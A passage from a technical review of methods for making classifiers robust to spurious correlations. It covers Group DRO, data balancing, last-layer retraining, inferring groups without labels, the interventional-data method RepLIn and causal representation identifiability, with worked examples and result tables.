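Suppose all four weights are 0.25 and $\eta_q = 0.1$. The algorithm draws a waterbird on land, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 14%, which is a loss of 2. The weight for that group becomes $0.25 \times e^{0.2} = 0.305$, or 0.289 after rescaling, and the other three fall to 0.237. These factors multiply over repeated steps, so if the algorithm drew from each group ten times, with a loss of 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.05 for the others, the weight for waterbirds on land would reach 0.70. As the network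 improves on that group, its loss falls and its weight grows more slowly.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex, but a deep network's loss is not convex. They compared the algorithm with ERM on three datasets. The third, MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the network predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, so the examples are grouped by their label and whether they contain such a word.

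| Training | Dataset | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
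| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

With standard training, Group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds but less than one point on the other two datasets. The networks fit nearly every training example, including those in the smallest groups, so every group's training loss is close to zero and the ERM solution is almost optimal for Group DRO too. The group weights have little effect because they multiply gradients that are close to zero.

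Strong weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, and early stopping prevent the network from fitting every training example. Some training errors are then unavoidable, and they raise the average loss least if they fall in the smallest groups. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, ERM's training accuracy on the worst group was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. Regularization lowered worst-group accuracy when used with ERM but raised it a lot when used with Group DRO.

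Models also generalize less well on small groups. Even with strong weight decay, Group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group, waterbirds on land, was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group, landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

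The group labels don't have to be exact. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. But wearing lipstick is closely correlated with gender, so this test is weak evidence about attributes that nobody suspected.

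### How balancing imitates an intervention

A simpler way to use group labels is to give the smaller groups more weight in ordinary training. Under some conditions, this has the same effect as tossing a coin for the background. Write $Y$ for the class, $B$ for the background and $X$ for the image. The observational distribution is

$$P(Y)\,P(B \mid Y)\,P(X \mid Y, B)$$

and a coin toss replaces $P(B \mid Y)$ with $1/2$. Weighting each example by $\tfrac{1}{2} / P(B \mid Y)$ turns the first distribution into the second. In Waterbirds, the weight is 10 for a bird on the unusual background and 0.53 for any other bird. Full group balancing also makes the two classes equally common, which raises the weight of a waterbird on land to 21.

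The weight can't be calculated for an empty group, because that would require dividing by zero. If the dataset has no pictures of cows on sand, a photographer can take some, but reweighting can't create them. A very small group causes a milder form of the same problem. Counting each of 56 photographs 21 times adds no new examples, and a network can memorize the 56 it has.

The calculation also assumes that $P(X \mid Y, B)$ would stay the same under a real intervention. This is reasonable for Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves. In ordinary photographs, the waterbirds on land might mostly be nesting gulls. Upweighting that group would then mostly upweight gulls, whereas choosing each bird's background by coin toss would put every species of waterbird on land.

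Balancing one attribute may also leave the label correlated with others. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) trained a network with ERM to predict hair color in CelebA and found that the portraits formed clusters in its last hidden layer by gender, age and the presence of a beard, although the training used no labels for these attributes. Balancing by gender may not remove a correlation between hair color and age. One could also balance age, but each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and leaves fewer examples in each.

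### Reweighting and subsampling

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of balancing groups. Reweighting draws examples from small groups more often. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA. The average in the table also includes MultiNLI and CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments.

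| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting by class | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 80.5% |

Subsampling came within two points of Group DRO on average, while using less than 5% of the images in each of the two image datasets. Its epochs took a median of 5 minutes instead of 39.

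The most surprising score is ERM's 85.5% on Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% with standard training. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 hyperparameter combinations per method and chose the best combination and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, ERM's score over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points, and every other method lost more than 10. Using group labels for validation thus raised ERM's score by more than the 7 points that separated it from Group DRO. The wider search probably helped too, because when Sagawa and colleagues chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy in one comparison, their ERM network reached only 63.7%.

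Reweighting depends on regularization much more than subsampling does. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only networks with weak weight decay and no early stopping, reweighting by group lost 12 points on average, Group DRO lost 10.3 and subsampling lost 1.5. They explain this with a linear classifier on data that it can separate perfectly. Without regularization, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. Removing some of those examples therefore moves the boundary, but giving some examples more weight doesn't.

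*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found the same difference between reweighting and subsampling when varying network size. Larger networks had higher worst-group error with reweighting and lower with subsampling. On CelebA, a large network with subsampling had a worst-group error of 15.1%, while a small network with reweighting had 25.6%.

Fixed weights can't always replace Group DRO's changing ones. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights exist when the loss is convex, but give a non-convex example in which none work. On MultiNLI, their reweighted network scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%. Idrissi and colleagues also found Group DRO clearly better on this dataset. They suspect that balancing is too drastic for it, because subsampling discards over 95% of the data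 to remove a correlation involving negation words, which appear in only about 7% of the sentence pairs.

### Retraining only the last layer

All these methods retrain the whole network, which may not be necessary. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain gray background.

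| Training images on the usual background | Worst-group accuracy, original test images | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any images of birds on the unusual background, but it recognized birds about as well as the other networks once the background was removed. The network therefore contained the information about the bird, but the background had more influence on its final prediction.

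The method that follows from this result, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard its last layer, which combines the features into a prediction.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small dataset in which every group is equally large.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced data from the validation set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. In the same comparison, Group DRO, which used group labels for the whole training set, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

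The Waterbirds result benefits from an unusually balanced validation set. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training data, about 140 of its 1,199 images show a waterbird on land, compared with 56 in the much larger training set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a validation set would normally be as skewed as the training data. CelebA's validation set comes from the original dataset, so the 41-point gain on CelebA is more convincing.

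The networks had also been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, before Waterbirds, so their bird features may have come from there. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, accuracy was 0% on the groups where it did not match. A new last layer could still classify the harder picture well when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, the new layer could also classify cars and trucks.

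ERM therefore often learns the stable features even when its predictions don't use them much. But retraining only the last layer has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to images without their usual texture, which raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to features from all layers and report higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

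### Methods without group labels in training

Annotating every training image is expensive, so several methods try to guess the groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the mistakes of a first network:

1. Train a network with ERM, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on data that include each of those examples many times and all others once.

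This works if the first network mostly follows the shortcut, because its mistakes are then mostly examples that contradict the shortcut. Garg and colleagues give a formula for how well the mistakes identify them. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples whose attribute matches the label, and $\epsilon$ the share of cases in which the first network departs from the attribute. The share of mistakes that come from the minority groups is then

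$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority groups make up 72% of the mistakes. If the second training set includes every mistake 20 times, their share of the data grows from 5% to 43%.

Training of the first network must stop at the right time because, as Le and colleagues point out, a network that fits the training data perfectly makes no mistakes to collect. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the stopping time and the number of copies of each misclassified example by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They report that Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on four datasets. But when Idrissi and colleagues reran it and tuned every method the same way, its average worst-group accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 73.5% for ERM and 76.2% for reweighting by class. Much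 of the original gain over ERM may thus have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) splits the examples into two parts so that a given network violates an invariance penalty as much as possible. It then uses the parts as environments for a method such as IRM or Group DRO. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that if the groups inferred in the first stage are inaccurate, the robust training in the second stage can fail. Other methods infer environments from auxiliary variables recorded with the data.

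*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines known or inferred environments with reweighting. An invariance penalty normally compares each environment's average loss, which depends mostly on its common examples. The method gives difficult examples more weight within each environment and uses the same weights in the loss and the penalty. On synthetic data with a strong spurious feature that reverses at test time, this gave 68.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 60.5% when the weights were used only in the loss.

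Garg and colleagues built the search for groups into the network. Their neural classification tree starts with one output for each class. After a round of training, it splits each output into an "easy" one for the examples it classified correctly and a "hard" one for its mistakes, then trains again with these as labels. The highest output determines both the predicted class and the inferred group. After one split, the hard outputs included 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men. They also included 29% of the women who aren't blond, so an inferred group can contain many examples from other groups.

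Their 2026 comparison also covers two older methods that work without group labels. GEORGE clusters the features of an ERM network, and ExMap clusters heatmaps that show which parts of each image influenced the prediction.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% |
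| EIIL | Validation | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |

Garg and colleagues produced new scores only for the neural classification tree and copied the others from earlier papers, so the table doesn't compare methods under equal tuning. Its ERM scores are far below those reported by Idrissi and colleagues. Five of the eight existing methods in the full comparison use group labels for validation.

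Methods that use no group labels can still benefit from the design of Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in its validation set, which required knowing each bird's background. Average accuracy on that set therefore gives half the weight to birds on the unusual background. CelebA is a better test of whether a method can do without group labels, and the best score there without them is about 3 points below Group DRO's.

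### Does data from other hospitals help?

Another way to enlarge a small group is to collect more examples elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a recurrent neural network on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic subgroup at the first hospital.

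The added data raised accuracy for some subgroups and lowered it for others. At one hospital, data from any other source raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". At another hospital, accuracy rose overall and for White patients but sometimes fell considerably for Black patients. More data from the same hospital usually helped, though another hospital's data often helped more.

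Tan and colleagues then tested three ways to predict which data would help. They tried choosing the source with the highest share of patients from the subgroup, the most such patients, or the patients most similar to those at the first hospital. None of these had a statistically significant relation to the change in accuracy. Balancing makes the attribute and label independent within one dataset, but a second hospital may also differ in its treatments, records and death rate.

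The tests may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Each used 400 patients, so a subgroup with a tenth of the patients has only 40, and one more error lowers the subgroup's accuracy by 2.5 points. Repeating each test on five splits of the data reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

Accuracy was more closely related to the gap between the share of patients for whom a model predicts the outcome and the share who actually have it. This is partly arithmetic, because if 20% of a subgroup die and the model predicts death for only 5%, it must be wrong about at least 15% of the subgroup. If the outcome is more common in the subgroup than in the rest of the data, the gap can persist no matter how many patients are added. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy improved most when they combined added data with recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's predicted probabilities to match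 the observed rates.

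## What is gained by knowing which variable was intervened on?

Group balancing reweights examples to imitate random assignment of a variable. Sometimes part of a dataset comes from actual random assignment, and whoever ran the experiment knows which variable was intervened on. IRM and Group DRO can treat that part as one more environment or group, but they don't use the knowledge of which variable it was. RepLIn, the method of Sreekumar and Boddeti, uses this knowledge. A hard intervention on a variable $B$ makes it independent of its usual causes, and RepLIn trains a network to make its internal representations of $B$ and of those causes independent too.

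In one of their examples, a network has to detect pneumonia ($A$) and fluid around the lungs ($B$) from chest X-rays. Pneumonia can cause fluid, so in ordinary records fluid is evidence of pneumonia. But if a ward drains the fluid from every patient before the scan, its absence is not evidence against pneumonia, and a network that relied on fluid will miss cases.

### Why adding interventional data is not enough

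A linear example shows what ordinary training does with interventional data. A predictor receives two noisy signals and has to predict $A$:

$$X_A := A + U_A, \qquad X_B := B + U_B$$

In the observational data, $B := A$. In the interventional data, an intervention replaces $B$ with a random draw independent of $A$. All the source terms, including this draw, are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

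With weights $a$ on $X_A$ and $b$ on $X_B$, the mean squared error on interventional data is

$$(1-a)^2 + a^2 + 2b^2$$

The term $2b^2$ only adds error, because $X_B$ contains no information about $A$ after the intervention. In the observational data, though, both signals measure $A$ equally well, and least squares gives them equal weight.

| Predictor | Weight on $X_A$ | Weight on $X_B$ | Observational error | Interventional error |
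|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no interventional data | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.778 |
| Least squares, 10% interventional | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.338 | 0.691 |
| Least squares, 50% interventional | 0.467 | 0.133 | 0.396 | 0.538 |
| Best predictor that ignores $X_B$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If $\beta$ is the share of training examples that are interventional, the least-squares weight on $X_B$ is

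$$b = \frac{1-\beta}{4-(1-\beta)^2}$$

This weight reaches zero only when all the data are interventional. When 1% are interventional, it is 0.328, barely below one third. Sreekumar and Boddeti prove more generally that, for linear models of this form, ERM relies on $X_B$ as long as the training data include any observational examples.

One remedy is to train on the interventional examples alone, which would give the last row of the table if data were unlimited. But interventional examples are usually scarce, and the observational ones still contain information about how $A$ affects the input. Another remedy, which Sreekumar and Boddeti call ERM-Resampled, gives the two kinds of data equal weight in training. In the linear example, this amounts to $\beta = 0.5$ however rare the interventional data are, so the error is 0.538. Ignoring $X_B$ completely would lower the error by only another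 0.038.

### Measuring dependence with HSIC

The networks in these experiments have a separate encoder for each variable, which turns the input into a representation, $F_A$ or $F_B$. A linear classifier then predicts each variable from its own representation. If $F_A$ reflected only $A$, and $F_B$ only $B$, the two representations would be independent on interventional data.

Sreekumar and Boddeti measure how far a network is from this with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For $N$ examples it is

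$$\mathrm{HSIC}(F_A, F_B) = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K H L H)$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $K$ is the similarity between examples $i$ and $j$ according to $F_A$, and the same entry of $L$ is their similarity according to $F_B$. A kernel function computes these similarities. The Gaussian kernel, for example, gives a value close to 1 for nearby representations and close to 0 for distant ones. Multiplying by the matrix $H$ subtracts the averages. HSIC is therefore large when examples that are similar in $F_A$ also tend to be similar in $F_B$.

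With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the representations are independent. Covariance is a weaker test. If $F_A$ is symmetric around zero and $F_B = F_A^2$, their covariance is zero even though $F_A$ determines $F_B$.

The normalized version, NHSIC, divides HSIC by $\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(F_A,F_A)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(F_B,F_B)}$ and lies between 0 and 1. When each representation takes just two values, NHSIC is the squared correlation. If the two values are equally common and the representations match on 90% of the examples, the correlation is 0.8 and NHSIC is 0.64. If they match on half, the correlation and NHSIC are both zero.

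On interventional data from Windmill, the artificial dataset where $B$ copies $A$ except under intervention, when a coin flip sets it, ERM's representations had an NHSIC of 0.786, and its accuracy on $A$ fell from 99.97% to 58.56%. ERM-Resampled had an NHSIC of 0.537 and an interventional accuracy of 68.65%. Sreekumar and Boddeti then trained networks of many sizes with resampling and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between NHSIC and the relative drop in accuracy. Every network with a large drop had strongly dependent representations, but so did some with little or no drop.

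### The two added losses

RepLIn adds two terms to the usual prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{dep}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dep}} + \lambda_{\text{self}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

For an intervention target $B$ with causes $A_1, \dots, A_n$, the dependence loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dep}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{NHSIC}\big(F_{A_i}^{\text{int}}, F_B^{\text{int}}\big)$$

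where "int" means that only interventional examples count. A network could make this loss zero by giving every input the same representation. The self-dependence loss discourages that by rewarding each representation for depending on its own label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{NHSIC}(F_B, B) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{NHSIC}(F_{A_i}, A_i)}{2(n+1)}$$

One training step with resampling works as follows:

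1. Draw observational and interventional examples in separate batches.
2. Compute the representations and predictions for both.
3. Compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ on both, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dep}}$ on the interventional examples only.
4. Update the encoders and classifiers to lower the total.

The dependence loss must leave out the observational examples because $A$ and $B$ are dependent there. In Windmill's observational data, $A$ and $B$ are identical, so two representations that both predict perfectly can't be independent. A penalty on those examples would push at least one representation to predict badly.

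The two added losses also conflict, since one adds information to the representations and the other removes it. Sreekumar and Boddeti tried 27,748 random pairs of weights on a linear dataset designed to encourage the network to predict $A$ from $B$. Raising $\lambda_{\text{dep}}$ from 0.001 to 1 with $\lambda_{\text{self}}$ fixed at 0.001 lowered the interventional error only from 1.89 to 1.76. The best pair reached 0.4, while they calculated that a fully robust model would reach 0.25. Finding that pair required measuring the error on interventional data, and a user with few such examples would have to hold some of them out of training.

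### What the proposition guarantees

Independent representations can still be wrong. In the linear example, $F_A$ could use only $X_B$ while $F_B$ uses only $X_A$. These representations are independent after the intervention, so the dependence loss can't distinguish this swapped solution from the robust one, where $F_A$ uses $X_A$ and $F_B$ uses $X_B$. The prediction loss is needed to rule out the swap.

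Adding up the training errors for $A$ and $B$, the robust solution scores 1 at every $\beta$, and the swapped solution scores

$$2 - (1-\beta)^2$$

Without interventional data, the robust and swapped solutions have the same training loss. At $\beta = 0.5$, the swapped solution is clearly worse, with a loss of 1.75. At $\beta = 0.01$, its loss is 1.02, so the training loss barely favors the robust solution.

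Proposition 1 of Sreekumar and Boddeti gives conditions under which the robust solution has the lower training error in the general linear model, $B := w_{AB}A$ and $X_A := w_A A + U_A$:

Write $v_A$, $v_B$ and $v_U$ for the variances of $A$, of $B$ after the intervention, and of the noise $U_A$. The share $\beta$ must be at least $1 - 1/|w_{AB}|$, and it must also satisfy at least one of two inequalities:

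$$\beta \geq \frac{v_A}{v_A + 2v_B} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \beta \geq \frac{v_U}{(w_A w_{AB})^2\, v_A}$$

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When all weights and variances equal 1, they require a third of the data to be interventional, but the direct calculation shows that any share above zero is enough. The proposition therefore doesn't give the minimum amount of interventional data needed.

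The proof also excludes mixtures of the two signals as trivial features, but $F_A = X_A + 0.5X_B$ and $F_B = X_B - 0.5X_A$ are informative and have zero covariance after the intervention. The conclusion still holds in the unit-variance example. At $\beta = 0.5$ this pair has a total training error of 1.20, and every other mixture of this kind is also worse than the robust solution.

### The Windmill experiment

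The main test of RepLIn uses 40,000 Windmill examples and varies the share that are interventional. At 1%, 400 examples are interventional, and the coin flip makes $B$ differ from $A$ in about 200 of them, the only training examples in which the shortcut fails. The table gives the accuracy in predicting $A$ on new interventional data, averaged over five runs.

| Method | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
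|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.9% | 69.9% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| ERM-Resampled | 73.7% | 71.2% | 73.6% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| IRMv1 | 78.2% | 74.8% | 78.6% | 76.3% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 80.1% | 81.0% | 80.4% | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| RepLIn | 87.9% | 87.8% | 83.2% | 73.6% | 67.5% |
| RepLIn-Resampled | 88.5% | 88.1% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 78.4% |

Only the resampled variant of RepLIn beats every baseline at every share of interventional data, though Sreekumar and Boddeti write that RepLIn does so without limiting the claim to that variant. Plain RepLIn trails IRMv1, Group DRO and three other baselines at 5%, and at 1% it also trails ERM-Resampled. When nearly every example in a batch is observational, the dependence loss is computed on only a handful of examples.

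The resampled variant leads the best baseline even at small shares of interventional data, by 6.5 points at 5% and by 4.5 points at 1%. It also loses little observational accuracy, which stays near 95.5%. Group DRO has a smaller gap between observational and interventional accuracy at the larger shares, but this is partly because its observational accuracy fell to between 82% and 85%.

RepLIn also made $F_A$ less dependent on $B$, as intended. At a share of 50%, Sreekumar and Boddeti held $A$ fixed and compared the distributions of $F_A$ for the two values of $B$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which would be zero if $F_A$ did not depend on $B$, averaged 0.475 for ERM, 0.398 for Group DRO and 0.166 for RepLIn.

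Two features of the experiment make it hard to say how much of RepLIn's lead comes from its added losses. RepLIn used two-dimensional representations, because independence was difficult to enforce in one dimension, while the ERM baselines used one-dimensional ones. Also, no baseline was trained on the interventional examples alone. $B$ is useless for predicting $A$ in those examples, and there are 20,000 of them when they make up 50% of the data, so a network trained only on them might have done well without the added losses.

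### Faces, comments and a larger graph

The tests on real images and text are less favorable. For CelebA, Sreekumar and Boddeti imposed a causal relation from smiling to gender by drawing a value for smiling, drawing a gender with a probability that depended on it, and picking a photograph with those two labels. For "interventional" data, they drew the gender independently. They did not alter the faces, so any other attribute correlated with gender in the original photographs remains correlated with it. In CivilComments, they made toxicity match the label "female" in the observational data and drew it independently in the interventional data.

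In both cases a frozen pretrained network computed the features, and RepLIn trained only small layers on top of them. ERM-Resampled was the only baseline.

| Dataset and interventional share | ERM-Resampled, observational | RepLIn-Resampled, observational | ERM-Resampled, interventional | RepLIn-Resampled, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 50% | 91.4% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 82.0% |
| CelebA, 5% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
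| CivilComments, 50% | 81.3% | 79.3% | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| CivilComments, 10% | 79.8% | 77.7% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments, 1% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 69.8% | 70.0% |

Sreekumar and Boddeti emphasize the relative drop in accuracy from observational to interventional data, which on CelebA is 4 to 7 percentage points smaller for RepLIn. But a method can shrink this drop by doing worse on observational data. When half the data is interventional, the accuracy gap narrows by 6.2 points, of which only 0.9 come from higher interventional accuracy and 5.4 from lower observational accuracy (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). As the linear example shows, we should expect some loss when a network gives up a shortcut that works. Still, a gain of one or two points on interventional data is modest. On CivilComments, RepLIn brings no measurable gain when 10% or less of the data is interventional.

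Heatmaps for smile detection highlight the lips for RepLIn and hair or a hat for ERM. The pictures are all ones that RepLIn classified correctly and ERM didn't, so they illustrate the intended difference but don't show how common it is.

A final experiment tests a larger graph. $A$ and $B$ are coin flips, $C$ is "$A$ or $B$", $D$ is "$A$ and $B$", and $E$ is "$C$ and not $B$". Each variable produces its own signal through a random network, and the input places the five signals side by side. The training data include interventions on $C$, $D$ and $E$, one at a time. There are six scores for each share, because the network predicts both $A$ and $B$ under each of the three interventions. Their averages are:

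| Interventional share | ERM-Resampled | RepLIn-Resampled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.3% | 96.5% |
| 30% | 81.2% | 83.4% |
| 10% | 78.4% | 77.5% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 76.5% |

The gain is large at 50%, small at 30% and gone at 10%, where RepLIn is behind in five of the six comparisons. On their project page, Sreekumar and Boddeti recommend the method especially when there are very few interventional training examples. The results on Windmill support this, and those on CelebA do to a lesser extent, but those on CivilComments and the five-variable graph don't.

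### What the method has to know

RepLIn requires the user to know which variable was intervened on, which examples are interventional, and which variables cause the target, and to have labels for the target and those causes. Causal direction matters because a variable's effects still depend on it after an intervention. If someone assigned exposure to a toxin at random, liver damage would still depend on exposure, so forcing the two representations to be independent would discard real information.

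The method doesn't need equations for how the variables affect each other or a graph of the relations among the causes. The independence also holds if $A$ and $B$ have a hidden common cause, because a hard intervention on $B$ cuts that cause's influence on $B$ too. This is an advantage over predictors built from causal coefficients, which can do badly when a hidden cause shifts.

A soft intervention weakens the dependence without removing it, so full independence is the wrong target. Sreekumar and Boddeti expect RepLIn to remain useful in that case but did not test this.

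### Recovering hidden variables from interventions

RepLIn uses labels for the variables, whereas interventional causal representation learning tries to recover the variables from unlabeled data. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) proved one of the early results. It assumes that the learner sees only the observation $x = g(z)$, where $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ are the hidden variables and $g$ is a polynomial that never maps two different $z$ to the same $x$.

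An autoencoder compresses $x$ into a code $\hat z$ and reconstructs $x$ from it. Perfect reconstruction reveals little about $z$, because $x$ can be reconstructed equally well from any invertible transformation of $\hat z$. The proof removes this ambiguity in two stages.

The first stage restricts the decoder to polynomials of the same degree as $g$. With one hidden variable and degree 2, reconstruction requires both $\hat z$ and $\hat z^2$ to be polynomials in $z$ of degree at most 2. If $\hat z$ had degree 2, $\hat z^2$ would have degree 4, so $\hat z$ must have degree 1. By the same reasoning, with more variables, each entry of the code is a weighted sum of the hidden variables plus a constant.

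The second stage uses data from a hard intervention that fixes $z_i$ at one value. The learner requires some entry of the code to be constant on those data. That entry has the form

$$\hat z_k = a^\top z_{-i} + e z_i + b$$

where $z_{-i}$ are the other hidden variables. They still vary in every direction, so $\hat z_k$ can be constant only if $a = 0$. Hence $\hat z_k = e z_i + b$, which is the hidden variable up to scale and shift. In pictures of two balls, for example, if someone fixes the height of the second ball while everything else moves, the only weighted sums that stay constant are multiples of that height.

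One such intervention on each variable identifies all of them, up to their order, scale and shift. The theorem makes no assumption about the causal graph. It also doesn't require a true intervention, since a set of ordinary images that share a background color has the same geometry as a set in which someone fixed the color.

Ahuja and colleagues also cover weaker interventions, as long as the range of values that $z_i$ can take no longer depends on the other variables, even if the probabilities within that range still do. The result is then weaker, because an entry of the code may mix several hidden variables, though not all of them. The entry isolates a single variable if the range is independent of every other variable.

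The experiments score recovery by the average correlation between each hidden variable and its match in the code, from 0 to 100. On data from random polynomials, one intervention per variable raised the score from 60–80 to 95–100. The method still scored above 97 in a setting that violates a condition of the theorem, where the polynomial had 286 terms and the observation only 200 dimensions. On rendered images of two balls, where $g$ is not a polynomial, one intervention per variable gave only 33–43. Fixing each variable at five different values in turn gave 77–88, and more values helped little. All of these data are simulated, and a physical device with known settings would be a harder test.

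### Later results and their assumptions

Later work relaxes the polynomial assumption but adds others. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes a result by Buchholz and colleagues for functions $g$ as general as deep networks. Observational data and one intervention on each variable are enough to recover the hidden variables up to order and scale, even if the intervention targets are unknown. Each intervention must do more than shift a variable's mean. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes the hidden causal model in this line of work as linear with Gaussian noise. The 2023 survey concludes that practical models are still lacking, despite the theory.

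*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) also drops the linear model. With two hidden variables, observational data and one hard intervention on each variable are enough for recovery, apart from finely tuned cases. For any number of variables, the paper proves recovery from a pair of different hard interventions on each. According to the review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), a 2024 result removes the need to know which interventions form a pair. The review also notes that soft interventions leave part of the graph undetermined because they don't remove the arrows into their targets.

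Most of these results allow only one target per intervention. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows several at once if $g$ is linear. Fixing three of the true variables stops all three from varying, while fewer entries stop varying in a scrambled code. The method therefore looks for the code with the fewest varying entries. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) recovers only the graph among the hidden variables. It needs at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable, and the number of hidden variables can also be unknown.

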